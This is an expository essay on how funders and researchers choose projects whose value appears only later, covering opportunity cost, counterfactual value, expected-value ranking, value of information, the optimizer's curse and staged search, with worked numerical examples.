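# Choosing research projects whose value shows only in retrospect

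## Why research value shows late and what opportunity cost means

Choosing research projects means deciding which scientific work should get money, time and people before anyone knows what it will produce. Government agencies, charities, companies and individual researchers all have to do this, and economists and philosophers have long argued about how. The value of research often becomes clear only years after it ends, and rejected projects usually never happen, so there is little to compare the chosen ones with. AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, is a hard case because nobody can yet test whether an approach has ultimately succeeded.

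### One grant, three proposals

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of three proposals. The first would test an existing drug against a new disease, the second would build a new kind of microscope, and the third would study how an obscure worm repairs its nerves. The funder's advisers score all three in the same arbitrary units. They give the drug trial a one in four chance of being worth 31 and expect it to be worth 3 otherwise. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives 0.25 × 31 + 0.75 × 3 = 10. They give the microscope a one in ten chance of being worth 62 and expect it to be worth 2 otherwise, which comes to 8. The same calculation gives 5 for the worm study.

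These are ex ante values. The ex ante value of a project is what one can expect it to be worth, judged with the information available before anyone runs it. Its ex post value is what it turned out to be worth, judged from some later date. Suppose the funder pays for the drug trial, the drug does little, and the trial proves to be worth 3. The ex ante value was 10 and the ex post value is 3, and there is no contradiction, because the advisers had thought 3 the likeliest result all along. (People who know how a story ended tend to think they could have foreseen it, which psychologists call hindsight bias.)

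The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought it was backwards to ask for a guarantee before pursuing an idea, since only the research could supply one. Fischer (2026) replies in *Scientific Promise* that ideas can be judged in advance by signs of promise, including a theory's track record, without any guarantee. Fischer uses the same weighted sum to calculate the expected gain from an experiment, but is wary of treating the result as a precise score. Someone has to list the possible outcomes, assign each a probability, and express gains in knowledge in the same unit as costs. It is doubtful that anyone can do all of this in basic research, and using the figures 10, 8 and 5 means assuming that the advisers could.

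The value of research is hard to observe directly even in retrospect, so funders use a proxy they can measure now, such as citations. But a paper's citations can stay low for a very long time. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) searched 22 million papers for work that attracted little notice for years and then a burst of it. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to those in its best year. They then scored the paper by adding up how far its actual citations fell below the line each year, with more weight on years when it had few citations. Papers score high if they go largely uncited for a long time and then gain citations suddenly.

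They found a continuous range from ordinary papers to sleepers, and many sleepers became influential more than fifty years after publication. A 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson went largely unnoticed for over a century. The vast majority of papers fall at the low end of the range, so judging them by early citations may do little harm. Unusual work seems more likely to be undervalued this way. The World Economic Forum's *Why we might be overlooking important scientific breakthroughs* (2016) describes a study in which highly novel papers, about 11 percent of the total, often drew few citations early on and more later.

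### What the funder gives up

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up when money, time or people go to a project. The opportunity cost of the drug trial is 8, the value of the microscope, which was the funder's best alternative. The worm study's value is not added to make 13, because the funder could not have had both the microscope and the worm study.

| Funder's choice | Ex ante value | Opportunity cost | Value minus cost | All alternatives added up (a mistake) |
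|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial | 10 | 8 | +2 | 13 |
| Microscope | 8 | 10 | −2 | 15 |
| Worm study | 5 | 10 | −5 | 18 |

Opportunity cost is useful because only the best choice is worth more than its opportunity cost. If a funder subtracted the last column instead, every project would show a loss, even the best one, and the funder would never fund anything.

When projects differ in size, the best forgone alternative can be a combination of projects. If the microscope and the worm study each needed only half the grant, the funder could support both. Together they would be worth 13, making them the best forgone alternative and the drug trial the wrong choice. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, account for this in their rule for comparing projects, which favors one over another exactly when it offers the better trade-off between expected gain in knowledge and cost.

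Professionals also have trouble with opportunity cost. In a survey of 199 economists, only 21.6 percent picked the "correct" answer to a multiple-choice question about it. Potter and Sanders (2012), in *Do Economists Recognize an Opportunity Cost When They See One?*, defend their colleagues by arguing that the term allows more than one method of accounting. For instance, one method counts the full value of the forgone option, while another first subtracts that option's own expenses. For three proposals at the same price, either method gives the same ranking if used consistently.

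The funder can't know how much it lost by choosing the trial, which proved to be worth 3, over the microscope. The microscope's value of 8 was an average over two possibilities, 62 and 2, so subtracting 3 from 8 doesn't give the actual loss. The trial, though disappointing, was still the better choice if the microscope would have been worth 2, but a much worse one if it would have been worth 62. Nobody built the microscope, so nobody knows which, and the opportunity cost remains an estimate even after the trial is over. The economist James Buchanan (1969) made this point in *Cost and Choice* when he invited readers to skip his preface. He told them that if they did, "you can never know what you will have missed", whereas those who read on could at least judge afterwards what they had gained.

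Buchanan went further. Econlib's *Cost and the Agony of Choice* says his view implies that cost exists only in the mind of the person choosing and cannot fall on anyone else. This looks too strong for research funding. Patients whom the microscope would have helped are worse off whether or not the funder ever thought of them, and an outsider could improve on the advisers' figure of 8 by checking how similar instruments had fared. Econlib's *Musings on Opportunity Cost* likewise argues that economists of the Austrian school were wrong to treat cost as a fleeting psychological event that nobody can measure. A narrower but still awkward part of Buchanan's argument survives, which is that opportunity cost can never be observed, even though better evidence can improve the estimate.

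Outsiders can seldom estimate the opportunity cost of funded research because they can't see the alternatives. According to Buck and Marcum (2025), in *Let Unfunded Grant Applications See the Light of Day*, science agencies almost never disclose the proposals they reject. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) receives over 50,000 applications for research project grants a year, while a public database that depends on volunteers holds 290 proposals, 65 of them listed as unfunded. Buck and Marcum's main example is Alzheimer's disease. About half of NIH spending on the disease went to work that mentioned amyloids, the proteins at the centre of the leading hypothesis, and critics suspect that this hypothesis crowded out its rivals. The rejected applications would show whether serious rivals existed, though not what research on them would have found.

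### What would have happened anyway

A project's counterfactual value is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, so it depends on whether someone else would have done the same work. If a drug company would have run the same trial a year later, the counterfactual value of the funder's grant is the value of having the results a year earlier. Opportunity cost depends instead on what else the funder could have done with the money.

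Carl Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774. The discovery mattered enormously, but *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* points out that Scheele's own contribution was fairly small, since Priestley would have discovered oxygen anyway. For the same reason, *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* advises researchers who want to make a difference to study discoveries that nobody else was close to making. This advice can reverse the ranking of two projects. If the company's plans cut the drug trial's expected difference from 10 to 2, and nobody else will ever build the microscope, then the microscope ranks above the drug trial.

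Winning a grant can make a surprisingly small measured difference to a researcher's output. Jacob and Lefgren's *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* compared winners and losers among all NIH applications for standard research grants and postdoctoral fellowships from 1980 to 2000, including those just on either side of the funding line. Winning led to about one extra publication over the next five years, a rise of roughly 7 percent for research grants and 20 percent for fellowships. Publications are only a proxy for research value, so the grants may have done more good than this. But Jacob and Lefgren suggest that the difference was small because many losers found money elsewhere.

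If other funders often support rejected projects, a refusal often does less harm than it seems to. The funder also learns what a rejected project was worth mainly when someone else paid for it, which is when the refusal did the least damage. When a refusal ends a project, there are no results to show what it would have been worth.

Working backwards from success has the same problem. The Good Science Project discusses an attempt to find which drugs had depended on NIH grants that a 40 percent budget cut would have removed. For 65 of 557 drugs, such grants funded at least a quarter of the research cited in the patent filings. But a citation does not prove that the drug would have failed without the cited work, and the count leaves out vaccines and other biologic drugs.

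### Why the value shows late

Physics Today's *Should scientists and funders de-emphasize the impact criterion for research grants* quotes the Harvard biologist Marc Kirschner, who wrote that "significant science can only be viewed in the rearview mirror". Scientists can be surprised by which of their own work proves significant. According to the World Economic Forum's *Can we really measure the impact of research?*, Salvador Luria, who won a Nobel Prize in 1969, answered congratulations with a cartoon of an old man learning from his newspaper that he had won the prize for something he vaguely remembered from 1934. But Kirschner's remark combines three obstacles to recognizing valuable research early, and they can't all be dealt with in the same way.

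The most obvious obstacle is that nobody knows the result yet. A funder cannot know whether a drug works until the trial ends. More data resolves this uncertainty, and careful design can reduce the risk of learning little. Fischer's example is the search for the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted in the 1960s. They had strong theoretical reasons to think that the Large Hadron Collider would find either the Higgs or something else new, so they stood to learn a great deal either way. Sometimes nobody has even considered the eventual result. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson could not get rid of the noise in a radio antenna, and one suspected cause was the pigeons living in it. The noise was radiation left over from the early universe. No adviser could have put a probability on that beforehand, but data settled this question too.

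A result can also be fully known before anyone makes the discoveries its uses depend on. The patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first declined to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered to telephones. Rosenberg argues in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that this was less foolish than it sounds, because the laser was no use for telephone transmission without optical fibre, and the fibre of the early 1960s was not good enough. The best transatlantic cable in 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, could carry 40,000. Further experiments on the laser would not have helped the lawyers, because they lacked knowledge about fibre that took years to arrive. Rosenberg complains that people fixate on the question "Will it work?" and calls the lawyers' condition ignorance rather than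 uncertainty, because they had no informative probabilities to work with.

Rosenberg admits that he picked his cases from the most important inventions of the century, so they show that great successes surprised people, but not how often an obscure result proves useful. BBVA OpenMind observes that expecting unanticipated benefits is no guide to dividing a budget among competing fields. The drug trial, the microscope and the worm study might all have such benefits. Even in hindsight, we may not know how much difference a result made. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, a witness told Canada's parliament that a 2005 paper by Katalin Karikó was put to use in the COVID vaccines in 2020, but could not say how much longer a vaccine would have taken without it.

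The hardest obstacle is that the standard of judgement may change. Galileo's telescope observations were not worth making by the standards of Aristotelian physics, but they helped to overthrow that physics and were well worth making by the standards of its successor. Fischer compares this to becoming a parent, a decision that can change the preferences by which one later judges it. More data does not solve the problem, because two people can agree on every observation and still disagree about what counts as an advance. Fischer cites a partial remedy from Szymon Miłkoś, who wants scientists to record what they privately consider worth pursuing, so that colleagues can examine their reasons. Those records would preserve the old standard for inspection, but scientists could not use them to learn the new one.

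### Whose choice it is

A researcher commits years of their working life to a project and has fewer alternatives than a funder does. For the worm biologist, the best alternative may be studying a different worm, since building microscopes would mean learning a new trade. The same project therefore has different opportunity costs for different people, even if their time is equally valuable.

Researchers can have good career reasons to hurry after a result that someone else is about to publish anyway, even though the counterfactual value of that work is close to nil. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports on a study by Hill and Stein of more than 1,600 races to publish between 1999 and 2017. Papers that came second were only 2.6 percent less likely to be published, but they were almost 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21 percent fewer citations over five years. In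 the theoretical model of *A Quest for Knowledge*, researchers left to themselves choose questions that are too narrow and fail too often. A funder in the model can improve both outcomes by rewarding discoveries further from existing knowledge.

A funder with a large budget spreads it across many people, so it can survive failures that would end a single researcher's career. For such a funder, the opportunity cost of a grant is the best project that the budget can no longer cover. *Opportunity costs in health care* (Sampson, Leech and Garcia-Lorenzo, 2023) describes an analogy from health economics in which the treatments a health service pays for are books on a full shelf, and the opportunity cost of adding one is the best book that no longer fits. Similarly, a funder of a hundred projects has to ask whether the weakest one it funds is better than the best one it turns away.

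There are five main views on how to choose projects: estimate each project's value and rank them, work in stages and revise, judge promise instead of success, keep many approaches going, or fund projects without forecasting their value. Their advocates disagree about how predictable research value is, how far to trust hindsight, what partial success is worth, and the opportunity cost of time.

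## Estimating expected value and ranking projects

A funder who picks one proposal out of forty has ranked it above the other thirty-nine, even if nobody wrote down a number. The best argument for explicit estimates is that funders rank proposals anyway, and colleagues can dispute the figures behind a ranking, or later compare them with what happened, only if somebody states them. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, extends this argument to problems like fusion power, where governments have to decide how much to spend without anyone knowing how hard the problem is.

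Estimates can be useful without being accurate. In *Science Policy*, an essay they wrote for British science advisers in 1985, Metcalfe and Georghiou (2026) expect estimates to provide consistent questions rather than precise answers. Suppose a research programme takes five years, costs £1 million at today's value, and finds its first application five years after it ends. With interest at 10 percent, and counting benefits up to twenty years from now, the programme breaks even if it yields about £362,000 a year once in use. Evaluators can then ask whether £362,000 a year is believable without having to predict the benefit. At zero interest the figure falls to £100,000, so two people who disagree about the programme may be disagreeing about the interest rate.

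### Benefit per unit of cost

If all proposals cost the same, the funder can pick the most valuable. When costs differ, the usual rule is to divide each project's expected benefit by its cost and fund from the top of the list until the money runs out. Metcalfe and Georghiou instead rank by net present value, which is benefits minus costs, both discounted for time. Their rule favours big projects too much when the budget is limited. Suppose a budget of 10 can pay for either one large project with a net value of 12 or ten small ones that each cost 1 and have a net value of 3. Ranking by net value selects the large project and gains 12, while ranking by benefit per unit of cost selects the small ones and gains 30.

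The ratio rule gives the best possible result if the funder can buy fractions of projects, money is the only constraint, and the value of each project doesn't depend on which others go ahead. But projects often can't be divided. Suppose the budget is 10 and the project with the best ratio costs 6 and is worth 12, while two others cost 5 and are worth 9 each. A funder following the rule buys the first project and then can't afford either of the others, although those two together would have been worth 18. The loss can't exceed the value of the first project that doesn't fit, because adding that project would make the list worth at least as much as anything the budget could buy. A funder can therefore ignore the problem when awarding a hundred small grants, but not when choosing between two telescopes.

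Dependence between projects is harder to handle. If two teams propose nearly the same trial, the second is worth little once the first is funded, and a list made beforehand won't reflect this.

### What a study adds to a decision

Some research is valuable because it helps someone decide what to do. Its value of information is how much it should improve the decision. In *Setting Research Priorities in Global Health* (2018), Woods, Rothery and colleagues calculate this by starting from the decision and asking which results would change it.

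Suppose a government is considering a policy that gains 100 with probability 0.4 and loses 50 with probability 0.6. Without research, the government should adopt it, because the expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10, compared with zero for doing nothing. If the government knew the outcome in advance, it would adopt the policy only in the good case, which raises the expected value to 0.4 × 100 = 40. Perfect knowledge therefore adds 30, which is the most that any study of this policy can be worth.

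Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether the policy is good or bad. The probability that the policy is good and passes is then 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the probability that it is bad and passes is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Adopting the policy only if it passes has an expected value of 0.32 × 100 − 0.12 × 50 = 26, so the study adds 16.

| Study | Value of the decision with the study | Value of the study |
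|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Right 55 percent of the time | 10 | 0 |
| Right 80 percent of the time | 26 | 16 |
| Always right | 40 | 30 |

The study that is right 55 percent of the time carries some information but is worth nothing, because the government would adopt the policy whatever the study found. A bad result would lower the probability of success only from 40 to about 35 percent, and adoption has a positive expected value as long as that probability is above one third. Woods and colleagues use the term "trigger point" for the value at which a decision changes, and they advise against research that has no plausible chance of reaching it.

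A study can pass this test and still be a poor use of money. In an invented example, Woods and colleagues suppose that a study would avert a net 1,025 disability-adjusted life years (years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death). If the study cost $1 million, and clinics in one country could avert each lost year for $200, spending the same money on the clinics would avert 5,000. This comparison matters only if the funder can spend research money on treatment. Otherwise, the opportunity cost is the best study left unfunded.

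Woods and colleagues confine their method to research that should affect health within 10 to 20 years, and exclude basic physiology. The drug trial from the earlier example fits the method well, because doctors will have to decide whether to prescribe the drug. The worm study doesn't fit, because no one's pending decision depends on how a worm repairs its nerves.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

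Cotton-Barratt models a problem of unknown difficulty as one that takes a fixed amount of resources to solve, and assumes that any smaller amount achieves nothing. Nobody knows that amount even to within a factor of ten, so Cotton-Barratt spreads the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale. Every doubling covers the same distance on that scale, so every doubling of the total resources used adds the same chance of success.

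Suppose a problem's difficulty, meaning the total spending needed to solve it, lies between $1 million and $1,024 million, and each doubling of spending in that range is equally likely to bring success. The range contains ten doublings, so each adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. Going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $512 million to $1,024 million. In general, if x and y are the lowest and highest plausible difficulties, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is ln(z/x) / ln(y/x). Each extra dollar adds less to that chance than the one before.

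To put a value on the extra dollar, Cotton-Barratt asks what would happen without it. Somebody will probably solve a solvable problem eventually, so the dollar's counterfactual value comes mostly from bringing the solution forward. With some further simplifications, the value per dollar is roughly

B × p / (R × ln(y/z)),

where B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending, z is total spending so far, and p is the chance of a solution before total spending reaches y. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt guesses a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50 percent chance of success by the time the world has spent a hundred times as much as it has so far. The result is about $22 of benefit per dollar.

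If the solution were due this year, an extra dollar would bring it forward by one five-billionth of a year, which is worth $200. The estimate is much lower because the solution may never come, and if it comes later, when yearly spending is higher, a dollar will speed it up by less.

The estimate is more sensitive to some guesses than to others. Raising the upper limit from a hundred times past spending to ten thousand times only halves the result, to about $11, because the estimate depends on the logarithm of the limit. Cutting the chance of success from 50 to 5 percent cuts the result to about $2. Cotton-Barratt thinks the modelling assumptions usually make the answer wrong by no more than a factor of two or three, but that doesn't include errors in the guesses themselves.

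The formula resembles a common rule among charity evaluators, who multiply a problem's importance by its tractability and its neglectedness. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that this rule, with suitable definitions, is true whatever the returns to effort look like, and so considers it uninformative by itself about future work. Cotton-Barratt's version makes predictions because it assumes that each doubling of effort helps equally. That assumption fails when people know more than the model includes. For example, nobody expects the next doubling of effort to send people to other stars, and a known but slow method would limit how difficult a problem could be. The model also assigns no value to partial success, which suits a threshold goal but not a graded one.

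Another simplification is that other funders carry on as before and that an extra dollar buys research at the going rate. But most scientists suited to the research are already busy with something else. *The Elasticity of Science*, by the economist Kyle Myers (2020), estimates how much money it takes to redirect them. Myers studied competitions in which the NIH set aside money for particular topics, looking at who applied and how close the topic was to their earlier work. Each competition offered roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject such as childhood brain tumours, as he explains in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*. Scientists would have to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30 percent, far more than the NIH's common grants provide.

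Similarity to past work affected applications much more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity affected applications roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. Winners shifted towards the funder's topic, but Myers found that the shift faded after four to five years.

Targeted grants may still be worthwhile despite these costs. Myers also found that they may attract more productive scientists, which could more than pay for the extra cost. But a funder comparing topics should include the cost of drawing people into them. A neglected topic can rank high based on the average cost of research, then fall in the ranking once the funder considers what it would cost to get the next scientist to switch.

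### A forecast and its later assessment

People rarely compare a numerical forecast of a research project's value with a later assessment. One team did so for a project by Baumsteiger, published in 2019, that developed an online exercise to encourage people to help others. The team forecast the project's value using only information available before it began. They estimated its likely effect from 30 results of earlier programmes, worked out how quickly such effects fade, and estimated the cost from the size of similar grants.

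The team estimated an average of 35 wellbeing-adjusted life years per dollar, a unit that combines how much better people's lives become with how long the improvement lasts. They thought such a project had a more than even chance of creating no value, and a one in four chance of being over ten times as effective as the best health and wellbeing charities. They later assessed the finished project at 7.5 per dollar, so the forecast was almost five times as high as the result. Both figures put the project far ahead of those charities, so the decision would have been the same.

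This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same team made both estimates, and they made the forecast after they had assessed the project. They excluded later data from the calculation, but they couldn't stop their knowledge of the result from influencing how they chose to calculate. They also predicted how widely people would use the exercise in the same way for both estimates, so a mistake there would shift both figures in the same direction and they would still agree. And the figure of 7.5 is itself a projection of future benefits, not a measurement of anyone's wellbeing.

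Another problem is that the team averaged the ratio of benefit to cost over possible outcomes, which can make a project with an uncertain cost look too good. If a project is worth 10 and is equally likely to cost 1 or 9, the average ratio is about 5.6. But a funder who paid for many such projects would spend an average of 5 on each and get only 2 per unit spent. Dividing the team's expected benefit of about 8 million wellbeing-adjusted life years by their expected cost of $340,000 gives about 24 per dollar instead of 35.

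One case can show that the procedure is workable and can give an answer that isn't absurd. Showing that it separates good projects from bad ones would take forecasts for a set of projects, including failures, and the team asks for at least ten more cases. There is far more evidence on whether expert reviewers can do better.

### Uses that nobody foresaw

The forecast covered only the exercise's intended benefit. A common objection to such estimates is that the most important uses of research often couldn't have been listed in advance. The lawyers at Bell Labs, for example, couldn't have listed optical fibre networks among the benefits of the laser.

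Defenders of estimates can reply that a funder can know how often projects of a certain kind have had unforeseen uses (the base rate) without being able to name those uses in advance. Suppose records show that one new instrument in fifty has an unforeseen use worth 200. This adds an average of 4 to the estimate for any proposed instrument, which raises the microscope in the earlier example from 8 to 12. If the same records add only 1 to a drug trial, the trial goes from 10 to 11, and the microscope becomes the better choice.

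The reply works for comparing kinds of research, but it doesn't help choose between two microscopes, since both get the same 4. It also requires records that include the failures. Metcalfe and Georghiou cite studies that found returns of 35 percent on hybrid corn research and 11.5 percent on polio vaccine research. Both were famous successes, and a base rate built from such cases would make almost any proposal look worth funding. If a few projects account for most of the unforeseen value, even a complete record may be too short to give a reliable average. Estimates are therefore still possible despite the objection, but they are much less precise for basic research than for drug trials.

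### The optimizer's curse

Even if each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the highest one will usually be too high. Suppose ten projects are equally good. The project ranked first will be the one with the largest error in its favor. On average, the funder will overrate it by about 1.5 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the error in one estimate). *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook passage that gives the figure as about 0.85 for three projects and about 2 for thirty.

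James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It weakens when some projects really are better than others, but more slowly than they first thought. They simulated three options whose true values were one standard error apart, and originally reported that the option with the highest estimate was overrated by 0.22 standard errors. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrected that figure to 0.54. The option with the highest estimate was actually the best one 73 percent of the time.

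The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is expecting too much from the top-ranked project, which may still be the right one to pick. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, it is still the best choice. The overestimate does harm when the funder compares that project with something outside the list, such as spending the money on clinics.

When some estimates are more uncertain than others, the ranking itself can be wrong, because the least certain projects have the best chance of a very lucky error. The remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what one would have expected of the project before looking at it closely. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, works through the arithmetic. The adjusted value is

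w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior, with w = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²).

In titotal's example, the true values of charities have a spread of 100 lives saved per million dollars around a prior of zero. For a well-studied charity, whose estimate has an error spread of 50, w is 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. For a speculative charity, with an error spread of 200, w is 0.2, so it needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally. In simulations with 15 charities of each kind, choosing the highest raw estimate picked a speculative charity 93 percent of the time, usually wrongly. Choosing the highest estimate after shrinkage picked a well-studied charity 90 percent of the time and was right in about three quarters of cases.

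Nobody knows the two spreads, because nobody observes the true values. The curse is weaker when several estimates share the same errors, or when the leading candidates have already had extra checking. The charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction, partly for reasons like these. It does multiply the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence comes largely from one experiment.

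Shrinkage doesn't necessarily count against speculative research, because the weight an estimate gets depends on the ratio between the spread of true values and the spread of estimation errors. If unusual projects are twice as hard to estimate but their true values also vary twice as much, their estimates deserve the same weight as those of ordinary projects. So people who disagree about a strange proposal may agree that the estimate is poor but disagree about how good strange proposals can be. Ranking by gut feeling instead of numbers wouldn't help. As titotal points out, gut feelings have errors too, so the curse applies to them just as much and may be worse.

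### Ranking follow-up studies without a shared prior

*When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) offers a method that a funder could use to rank follow-up studies even if its advisers can't agree on a prior. The method applies when a policy has already been studied once and the funder must adopt it, reject it or pay for another study. The A-value is the cost at which another study stops being worthwhile. Calculating it requires only the first study's estimate and standard error, plus an assumption about how precise the next study would be.

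Instead of averaging over a prior, Epanomeritakis and Viviano choose the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest. A rule's regret is how much worse it does on average than someone who already knew the policy's true effect. Regret is largest when the effect is large enough to matter but small enough for the first study to miss, since that study would probably have detected an enormous effect. Another study is therefore worth more when the first estimate is close to zero relative to its standard error, and also when the standard error is large.

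The funder ranks the possible follow-ups by A-value per unit of cost and funds them in order until the next one would exceed the budget. This is benefit-cost ranking again, but it measures protection against the worst case instead of expected benefit. Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied the method to 42 cash-transfer programmes, assuming that each policy decision concerned a $10 million rollout. The median A-value was about $3,500 and the mean about $310,000, so a few programmes accounted for most of the value of further research. If each follow-up cost $500,000, only three would be worth running.

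Their top choice was a programme in Nepal, where the estimated effect was −3.9 with a standard error of 37. They compared this with a method that estimates a prior from all 42 programmes and shrinks each result towards it. That method ranked Nepal close to last. The other programmes supply 99.7 percent of the weight in Nepal's shrunken estimate, so a second study as imprecise as the first would almost certainly not change the decision. The two methods differ in how far they treat results from other countries as evidence about Nepal. If those results are good evidence, the follow-up would be a waste of money.

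Epanomeritakis and Viviano also ran simulations, in which the A-value generally did better than shrinkage. But they set each programme's true effect equal to its original estimate, which treats the errors in those estimates as real differences between programmes and so puts shrinkage at a disadvantage. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method a funder should prefer when similar programmes exist. The A-value is easier to defend when there are few other programmes to compare, or when they differ too much to be a guide. It leaves out any benefits lost while people wait for the second study, and it can't rank proposals that haven't had a first study.

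## Working in stages and revising the choice

A funder can begin work before settling the ranking. In the opening example, the drug trial was worth 10 on average and the microscope 8, with a one in ten chance that the microscope would be worth 62 and a value of about 2 otherwise. Suppose a prototype costs a tenth of the grant and shows which value the microscope would have. If the prototype works, the funder finishes the instrument. If it fails, the funder spends the remaining nine tenths on a smaller drug trial, worth 9. The plan's expected value is 0.1 × 62 + 0.9 × 9 = 14.3, higher than that of either project alone, even though it starts with the lower-ranked project.

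The extra 4.3 is a value of information that comes from a project's own first stage rather than from a separate study. The gain disappears if the prototype takes so long that the drug trial is no longer possible.

### The most informative step first

Researchers often begin with the easy parts of a project, then meet an obstacle in the hard part that makes the easy work useless. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2018) recommends starting with whichever step is most informative per unit of time. For example, a project might need two steps to succeed: step A, which takes one week and fails 10 percent of the time, and step B, which takes two weeks and fails 60 percent of the time. A researcher who starts with A goes on to B 90 percent of the time, so the project takes an average of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 weeks. Starting with B reduces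 the average to 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.4 weeks, because the researcher can skip A whenever B fails.

In general, the step with the higher probability of failure per week should come first. That ratio is 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. With many steps, sorting them from highest ratio to lowest gives the best order, because swapping two neighbouring steps shortens the average time whenever the later one has the higher ratio. Sorting removes the need to compare every possible order, which Steinhardt thought made the method impractical for many steps.

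This calculation assumes that a failure shows only at the end of a step. If it is equally likely to show at any moment, the right measure is ln(1/p)/t, where p is the step's chance of success and t is its length. The two measures can rank tasks differently. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40 percent of the time. The first measure puts the easy task first, and the second puts the hard task first. The order hardly matters in this example, though. If failures show only at the end, starting with the easy task takes 246 minutes on average, and starting with the hard one takes 252.

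Steinhardt expects it to be more useful to test whether each step is feasible before completing any of them. A researcher who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and look at them before preparing the rest. Someone building a system with one difficult component can first substitute a version that is given the correct answers. If the system still performs badly, the real component isn't worth building.

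A failed attempt may be only weak evidence against the general approach, because the researcher may have tried only a thousandth of the ways to carry it out. Steinhardt therefore wants an argument for why an approach is doomed, and doesn't count a loss of enthusiasm as one. Steinhardt made little progress for over a year before adopting these habits, then finished a project every four months on average. This is one person's record, and Steinhardt changed other things at the same time. The rule also doesn't help researchers judge whether the goal is worthwhile. It would help an engineer find out quickly whether the microscope can work, but not whether biologists will learn anything important from it.

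### Reservation values

Steinhardt's rule applies when every step must succeed. Sometimes, though, several projects compete to do the same job, and only the best result gets used. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) represents such projects as closed boxes. The searcher knows the odds for each box, pays to open them one at a time, learns the value of each box on opening it, and can stop at any time and keep the best result so far.

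Weitzman's solution gives each project a reservation value z, the sure payoff that would make a searcher indifferent between taking it and trying the project. Suppose the searcher already has z. Trying a project that costs c and turns out to be worth x leaves the searcher with the larger of x and z, minus the cost. The searcher is indifferent when

z = E[max(x, z)] − c,

where E stands for the average over possible outcomes. Subtracting z from both sides and moving the cost across gives

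c = E[max(x − z, 0)].

The cost of trying the project then equals the average amount by which it would improve on z. The best policy is to try projects in order of reservation value, highest first, and stop once the best result so far is worth more than the reservation value of every untried project.

Suppose a long shot has a 20 percent chance of being worth 100, a safer project has a 50 percent chance of being worth 60, and each costs 5. For the long shot, 5 = 0.2 × (100 − z), so z = 75. For the safer project, 5 = 0.5 × (60 − z), so z = 50. The long shot has the higher z, so the searcher should try it first, even though its expected value after costs is 15 and the safer project's is 25.

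The full calculation confirms this. If the long shot comes first, the searcher stops when it succeeds and otherwise tries the safer project, for an average gain of −5 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 25 = 35. If the safer project comes first, the long shot is worth trying even after a success, because a 20 percent chance of gaining another 40 is worth 8 and costs 5. It is also worth trying after a failure, so the searcher always tries both, and the average gain is 34. The long shot's low odds do little harm because the searcher can fall back on the other project.

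The same happens in Weitzman's own example, where one new production technology was cheaper and quicker to develop than its rival, less risky and better on average, yet the firm did best by developing the rival first. Doing so raised the expected value only from 55.9 to 56.3. If a searcher can try only one project, as may be the case for a researcher on a short contract, the ordinary ranking by expected value is correct.

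Weitzman knew that his model left out a lot, including the option of abandoning a project halfway. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, describe a later extension by Kleinberg and colleagues that allows this. Each project has several stages. The searcher recalculates a project's reservation value after each stage and always advances the project whose current value is highest. But if one project's result carries information about another's, there is generally no simple rule. The rule can also fail when the searcher may take an option without inspecting it, as a doctor might prescribe a drug without waiting for a trial. *The Gittins Index* (2025) attributes this failure to the extra choice, because a single number per project is no longer enough to decide both whether to inspect it and whether to take it.

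### Finished projects of unknown value

The most troublesome assumption here is that opening a box reveals its value. When the worm study ends, the funder has a paper whose value may not be clear for decades.

*Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) covers searchers who open a box and see only a signal of its value. They can still use Weitzman's rule if they replace the value x with its expected value given the signal. The table applies this to the long shot and the safer project, assuming that a finished project gets a verdict of success or failure that is right a certain percentage of the time.

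| Accuracy of the verdict | Long shot's reservation value | Safer project's reservation value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 75 | 50 |
| 90 percent | 50 | 44 |
| 80 percent | 34 | 38 |
| 50 percent (no information) | 15 | 25 |

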